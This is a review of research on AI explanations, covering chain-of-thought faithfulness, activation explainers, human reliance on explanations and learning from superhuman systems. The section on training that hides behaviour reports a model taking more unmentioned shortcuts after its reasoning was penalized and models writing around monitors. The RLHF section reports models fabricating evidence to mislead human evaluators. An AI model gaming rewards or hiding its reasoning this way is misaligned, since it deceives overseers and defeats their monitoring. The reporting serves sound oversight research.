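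The researchers turned the results into 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences from earlier in the text. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a clue, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the sentence it depended on were missing. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They could earn bonuses for high scores and spent an average of 52 seconds per question.

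Participants picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A scientific background, more education, experience with AI and extra time made no detectable difference. Agreement between participants helped only a little. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 40% of the time.

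People scored 37.8% on questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9%, below chance, on questions about Qwen3's. Each model supplied only about half of the questions, so a few unusual ones could explain much of the gap.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a sensible reader would pick the one that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model starts working out what to find first. Removing the sentence that gives the length changed nothing, presumably because the problem itself still contained the number.

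The example supports a milder conclusion than Levy and colleagues' claim that people fundamentally misread how models use language. Readers looked for the fact that the target sentence needs, while the experiment measured what made the model write that sentence next. A filler phrase can change the order in which a model states its facts without affecting the result, and both models solved every problem in the study. The experiment therefore shows that people could not reconstruct the sentence-by-sentence process, even in arithmetic they could easily do themselves, but not whether they misjudge which steps the final answer depends on.

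### The steps that change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching the answer it finally gave. Let *V* be the share of continuations that end in that answer when the model continues from the text before the step, and *Q* the share when it continues from the text that includes the step. Then:

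importance of the step = *Q* − *V*.

The researchers estimated these shares by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake. The first time, it looked in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the final answer didn't change. The second time, it looked at the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and its chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. That step has an importance of 0.42, although the two passages read almost alike.

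Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 0.1. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, about 1.8% of steps qualified. They then asked whether language models, acting as readers, could find those steps from the text alone.

The best untrained reader beat chance but scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would allow. The researchers then trained models as critics on solutions with known importance values and had them rank the steps of new solutions. The table gives the share of the critics' highest-ranked 0.5% of steps that were consequential.

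| Final answer of the solution | Random picks | Trained critics | Practical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 2% | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | about 2% | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics could find the decisive step in many wrong solutions but in few right ones. Part of their success on wrong solutions may come from learning to flag last lines, because the decisive step there is often a last line that states an answer without support. In right solutions, the decisive step tends to look like nearby steps that only seem decisive. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains little of the information they needed.

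This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn how a model solved a problem by reading its written reasoning. People might do better than the critics, but nobody has tested this. The solutions also came from small models.

Importance in this sense also differs from logical necessity. If a model would always have worked out some part of a calculation, the step that does so has an importance of zero, even though the answer depends on it. An explanation of why the answer is right has to include that step, while an explanation of how the model got there should include the point where it noticed the wrong sign, which a clean proof would leave out.

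Du and colleagues also applied their measure to hints. They gave a model 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its answers contained at least one consequential step. When given a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model followed it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its answers contained such a step. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. A model could therefore pass the usual test of faithfulness by mentioning the hint, even if its written reasoning made no difference to its answer.

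### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, without asking how the model reasoned. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, the explanation is good in this sense, even though the answer is wrong.

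For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people recorded what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers then put the questions to the original model and calculated two scores:

precision = the share of predicted answers that matched the model's actual answers;

generality = 1 − the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implied an answer.

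The explanation "humans don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it applies to more questions, which also gives it more chances to be wrong about the model. Readers had to follow the explanation where it applied and use ordinary human knowledge elsewhere. Part of any mismatch with the model's answers may therefore come from the model lacking that knowledge, for example if it answered as though pigs were not omnivores.

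On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering was not much more useful for prediction than explanations they wrote afterwards.

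People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and coherence, did not correlate with its precision. The Casablanca explanation is factually correct and coherent, but it leads readers to the wrong prediction. Chen and colleagues infer that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more informative about the models. Such training rewards plausibility, so it could produce explanations that people like better without learning more about the model.

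The 80% also overstates what the explanations contribute, because readers could often have guessed the model's answer without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) accounts for this by scoring an explanation on how much it improves a predictor's guesses. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, then guesses the model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it.

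An explanation can have either simulatability or process faithfulness without the other. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, yet no person could predict anything from it. A rule of thumb that the model never used may predict its answers very well, at least until a case arises where the rule and the model's actual process give different answers.

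### Training that hides behaviour

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Developers who see a model planning to cheat may be tempted to penalize the plan. Training on that penalty can make the model cheat less often or mention cheating less often, and the second may be easier.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in one of Google's training runs. A penalty meant for a model's shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) had also acted on its written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any product, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose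 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate from these figures, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, about 11 were silent. By the end, it took about 126, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored the model by looking for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. Most shortcuts still left some trace in the text, so reading it remained useful, but less so with every round of training.

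In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the accident as one reason it doesn't penalize what its models write while reasoning.

Some models can control what they write when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of this ability, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A model with that much control could leave a consideration out of its written reasoning if it had a motive to.

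Other changes could make the text matter less without anyone penalizing it. In September 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model run its text through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. A model that can loop internally depends less on writing down intermediate results. Hashim reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true.

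*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki also helped write a 2025 paper asking developers to disclose changes of this kind. Whatever Astra's design, the tests described so far all examine text, so they cover less of a model's reasoning when more of it happens before the model writes.

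### Explainers that read internal states

An explainer could instead look at the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing a text. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A neuron here is a single unit of the network, which produces one number for each token. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "references to films".
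2. A second copy of GPT-4 sees the explanation but not the activations, and estimates how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the estimated and the real activations, which is the explanation's score.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the estimates are 0, 6, 0 and 6. The correlation is 0.90, so the explanation would get a high score. The method is a test of simulatability in which a model takes the reader's place and predicts the behavior of a neuron instead of a whole system.

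Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, and so did explanations written by people, perhaps because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and have no short description.

A high score also shows only that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active, not how the rest of the network uses its output. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' causal role by intervening on them. They found that even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind those explanations implied.

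More recent explainers take in many activations at once and answer questions about them. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to do this using examples whose answers they already knew. Suppose a model is told to talk like a pirate. The researchers record its activations, feed them into a second model that hasn't seen the instructions, and train that model to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" After enough examples, the second model can answer questions about activations from new conversations.

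Karvonen and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025). To check the answers, they used models in which researchers had planted something, such as a secret word that the model had learned to hint at but never reveal. The explainer had to name the word from the model's activations. The best versions of the explainer matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on three of four such tasks, though they had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way.

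Planted secrets give researchers a known answer to check explanations against, which tests of written reasoning usually lack. They don't show whether the explainer will be right about something nobody planted. The explainer is also a language model, so it may guess from its own knowledge. In 2025 Li and colleagues found that a model could do well on several earlier tests without access to the other model's activations, because it could work out the answers from the input text. A convincing test therefore needs questions that a model can't answer from the input text alone.

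Researchers at Anthropic tried a different check in 2026, using what they call natural language autoencoders. One model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must contain much of the activation's information. This check doesn't require known answers, so it works on any activation. But the description could still include invented details that don't worsen the reconstruction, or use ordinary words as a code that only the second model can decode.

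These explainers face the same problem as the translators of written reasoning, but their explanations are harder to check. A reader who doubts a translation of a formal proof can at least read the proof, but very few people can look at a list of several thousand numbers and tell whether an English description of it is right.

### When the process matters

Some researchers would set process faithfulness aside. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers legibility and coverage scores as a more practical measure. Users of proofs have an even stronger case for ignoring how the model reasoned. If a kernel has accepted the proof, an account of how the model found it gives them no further reason to believe the theorem. A clearer argument may serve them better, even if the model never considered it.

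This position is right as long as the check covers everything the user cares about, which is common in mathematics but much rarer elsewhere. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a flaw they don't cover. A loan decision has no independent check beyond the bank's own rules, and two systems that both follow those rules on last year's applications may treat next year's differently. People who ask what a system will do next are asking about its process, because that process will produce the next answer.

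Users don't necessarily need a complete account of a machine's reasoning. An engineer can predict much of what a system will do from its record alone, if new cases resemble old ones. An explanation can warn about cases that don't. For this purpose, an omission matters if the missing factor could change. For example, if an explanation omits that a model defers to professors, the omission won't affect users' predictions until someone tells the model that a professor disagrees. If users will never mention professors, they lose little by not knowing about this deference.

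Deliberate deception is the hardest case for the view that explanations need not be faithful. If a model is deceiving people, its behaviour under observation is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and its written reasoning may be little evidence of either. There was no evidence that the unstated shortcuts in Google's run were part of a plan to deceive, but they still made the text a worse guide to what the model was doing. A developer deciding whether a system is safe to deploy needs evidence about its internal process, and present methods provide only some.

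Until they improve, people can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. The bank can take a sample of past applications, change only the postcode, and submit them again. If the decisions change, the explanation that blamed the applicant's debts left out something important, even if it sounded convincing. If they stay the same, postcodes probably don't matter, but the bank still knows nothing about the factors it didn't think to vary. An explainer that reads activations could suggest other factors to test, which would be useful even if it is often wrong.

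## What people can do after reading an AI explanation

The bank in the previous example can test an explanation by resubmitting old applications. Most readers will just read the explanation, decide whether to accept the answer and move on, so how the text affects them matters a lot.

Studies of human readers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Judging an answer means telling whether it is right. Appropriate reliance means taking an AI system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Transfer means solving new problems without the system. A student who reads an AI-written physics solution might miss a false step, trust the system because it is nearly always right, and be unable to solve the next problem alone.

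### Explanations that make people agree

An explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI system more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that this could account for most of the earlier positive results. In one earlier study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that explained its answers. But the system alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answers.

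Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the system. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

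On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the system's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either they or the system alone. When they also saw an explanation, the figure was 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A short calculation shows how these effects can cancel out. As in the earlier formula for accepted solutions, *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so

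people's accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose the system is right 84% of the time (*p* = 0.84), as in the review tasks, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Their judgments will be correct 89% of the time. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 97% and 55%, their judgments will still be correct 89% of the time, even though they now accept more than half of the system's wrong answers.

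Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. When a person instead of a program chose the highlights, accuracy didn't improve significantly either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version said the system's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

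The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the system's answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the questions it got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to be more careful with the system.

### When checking costs less than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many famous problems in computer science also have solutions that are quick to check but may take an enormous search to find.

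Highlighted words rarely help a reader check an answer. Knowing that the word "delicious" in a beer review influenced the system doesn't tell a reader whether the reviewer liked the beer overall. Even a good explanation may allow checking in only one direction. For example, if a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and classified each by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together always outperformed either alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

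They also argue that process faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone making a single decision, because users often can't tell whether an answer is right from an accurate account of how the system reached it. The bank would still need such an account to find out whether the system is using postcodes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance, which they measured as the share of the system's wrong answers that people accept. They asked 340 participants which of four exits led out of a maze and gave them advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone had been right 83.5% of the time. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted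 path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The path made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it on 50 × 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task.

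Three further results support this. When the researchers gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up…") instead of a picture, people relied on wrong answers as much as if they had seen no explanation, although the words contained the same information. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

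The results on mazes may be hard to reproduce with arguments. The researchers designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible flaw, but a language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer whose flaws are harder to spot.

Two studies from 2026 fit these older findings. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an improved display raised people's confidence but hardly their accuracy, which confirms that people can value an explanation that doesn't improve their judgment. *Beyond Scores* (2026) had more encouraging results from testing an assessment tool on trainee teachers. Errors fell most in the group that received full support, including explanations, with the largest errors falling especially sharply. A group with more limited support also improved, but less consistently. The explanations broke each judgment into criteria that a teacher could apply, such as whether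 a pupil lacked some earlier piece of knowledge, so they probably made checking easier. The study describes this evidence as preliminary.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to detect, even if nobody intends to deceive.

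In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

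The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages or one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. They had no large set of ratings for programs. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

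| Task and reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss.

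The trained models made up more convincing evidence, chose misleading quotations, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained models' programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

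People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't simply trying less hard. The reward seems to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

The experiment used small models from 2023, and people would probably have caught more mistakes if they'd had more than three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Still, the results are the opposite of those in the 45-second contractor study, where training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to judge. Both methods reward a model for convincing an evaluator, but the verifier was also trained on known answers to recognize correct solutions. A developer who rewarded an explainer for explanations that users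 like, without checking whether they are true, would risk the effect that Wen and colleagues found.

### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

Someone who can recognize a good answer may still be unable to produce one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas that only a machine had used. The machine was DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible sequences of moves.

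The researchers started from positions in which the search had preferred one line of play to another. They recorded the network's activations at each step *t* of the preferred line (*z*⁺ₜ) and of the rejected line (*z*⁻ₜ). Then they looked for a list of numbers *v*, which they call a concept, such that at every step

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 4) in the rejected one, then *v* = (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1 and meets the condition. Of the lists that meet it, the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of its numbers zero. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

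Many of these lists describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they collected positions that fit it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

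A second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its list of numbers more accurately than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the first filter. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they solved puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and lines from its search. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again unaided.

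| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Nobody named the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), prints a sample of AlphaZero's calculations, with eight moves for White, Black's replies, a few alternatives, and the verdict "White is better".

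In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black pushes a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of the four afterwards.

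The researchers describe this concept only loosely in words, and say their description may not capture it fully. If the grandmasters did learn it, they learned it from examples, as people often do in chess, rather than from an explanation in the usual sense. So an explainer may not always need to put a new idea into words.

The evidence that the four grandmasters learned the concepts is weak. All of them received the teaching, so there was no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player might also start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, like the student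 networks that trained on random ones. Because so few world champions were available, the researchers tested more concepts instead, and they call the result a proof of concept.

### Why Go players improved

Go has provided far more data on how experts learn from machines. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players could study its moves but could only guess at the reasons for them. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, also showed the candidate moves, an estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and a predicted continuation of the game.

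Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these dates to compare learning from a machine's moves with learning from its analysis. They examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020, and calculated for each

gap = *V*(position after the program's move) − *V*(position after the player's move),

where *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would give a 60% chance and the player's move gives 56%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average was 3.52.

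The gap hardly changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly once players had Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game. South Korean men must do 18 to 24 months of military service, and players who were serving had little access to Go programs, so they provided a comparison group. Their gap stayed roughly level while other players' gaps narrowed.

Other studies found similar gains. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves improved by about two percentage points within two years of a free program becoming available, and that younger players gained considerably more. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which covers 5.8 million professional decisions from 1950 to 2021, attributes part of the improvement to players trying moves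 that nobody had tried before. They may have invented some of these moves and copied others from the programs.

Tournament players normally work without help, so the improvement counts as transfer. The same measure can reveal when a player did have help. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, applied it to a 13-year-old professional who admitted using a program in an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her other matches.

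It is less clear that seeing the analysis caused the improvement. Leela Zero also let players practise against it and try out any position as often as they liked, which AlphaGo's published games did not. In an essay on the Go results, Karlsson also points to the huge amount of practice this allowed. Players in the army missed this practice too, and played in at most one tournament a month. Memory could explain part of the improvement in early moves, since opening positions recur more often than later ones. Because Leela Zero supplied the scores, a player who copied the moves it rated highest would score well by definition.

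The studies therefore give good evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman system they can question, but weaker evidence that they learned from its explanations. An explainer for mathematics or medicine might do well to let readers ask, as Leela Zero does, what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### Tutors that do the student's work

Ordinary teaching allows better experiments, because researchers can assign students to different kinds of help and then take the help away. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in high school mathematics. According to the summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better on practice problems but worse when they later had to work alone. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided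 this harm.

Judged by practice scores alone, the unrestricted tutor would have looked like a success. The students may well have agreed, since people judge their own understanding badly. The result for the guardrails is also modest, because avoiding harm does not show that they taught students more than ordinary practice does.

*AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in an undergraduate physics course. The trial compared a purpose-built AI tutor with an active learning class, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. Students with the tutor learned more in less time and were more engaged and motivated.

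How much reasoning a tutor leaves to the student is the design feature that best explains the different results. An unrestricted tutor can give the answer whenever a student asks, so the student can finish the practice without doing any of the reasoning that the later test requires. A tutor designed for teaching can withhold the answer and ask the student for the next step. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the experiments also differed in subject, age group and what they compared the tutor with.

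Seeing a complete solution doesn't always harm learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* describes an experiment with 274 people in which the help included worked solutions. People who received ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Students may learn from a solution if they study it after trying the problem, but may not if they copy it first.

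*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, reaches a similar conclusion. Its system asked students about their strategies and was not allowed to supply answers. The study found that such a system can help students manage their own learning, and suggests that the system's design may matter more than the underlying model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis of many earlier experiments, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, although ChatGPT-4 was much better at reasoning. Both models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at solving problems will also be better at teaching.

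Weinreich's and Tao's doubts about learning from finished, polished text are anecdotal, though they fit these experiments. Thorne's early lecture on the Riemann proof is also anecdotal, and it suggests that an expert can quickly learn a good deal from machine-made mathematics. Nobody has given mathematicians an AI-written explanation, taken it away, and measured which new problems they could solve.

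### Language models as stand-in students

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes test explanations on another model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) treats the model that needs explaining as a teacher and trains a student model to predict the teacher's answers. During training the student sees the teacher's answers, with or without explanations. Then it has to predict answers to new questions with no explanations available. In simplified form,

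value of the explanations = accuracy of a student trained with them − accuracy of a student trained without them.

Withholding explanations in the final test prevents students from copying answers out of them. A student who reads "this review is positive because the writer praises the taste" can answer "positive" without learning anything. The test also gave sensible results when people had written the explanations, and the kinds of explanation that worked best were fairly consistent across student models.

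A high score may not mean that the explanations would help people. The student's task is to match the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, so the test measures simulatability. It measures transfer in the sense used here only if the teacher is always right. The student can also learn from material that means little to a person. The most effective explanations in the study were attention weights, numbers that show how strongly a model draws on each word. Another network can adjust its own attention to match these weights, which a person can't do.

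People may also lose more than a model would when knowledge passes from teacher to student. In *CLUES* (2022), teachers wrote explanations of how to sort examples into categories, and students tried to sort examples using those explanations. The best teachers often sorted almost perfectly, but their students did significantly worse on many tasks. Students given explanations from the worst teachers usually did no better than chance.

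Schut and colleagues' chess experiment allows a direct comparison between human learners and a student network, because every concept the grandmasters studied had first passed the test with the network. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. With about four puzzles per concept, some of those failures may be due to chance. The filter could also have rejected concepts that grandmasters could learn, since nobody tested them on the 97.6% of candidates it removed.
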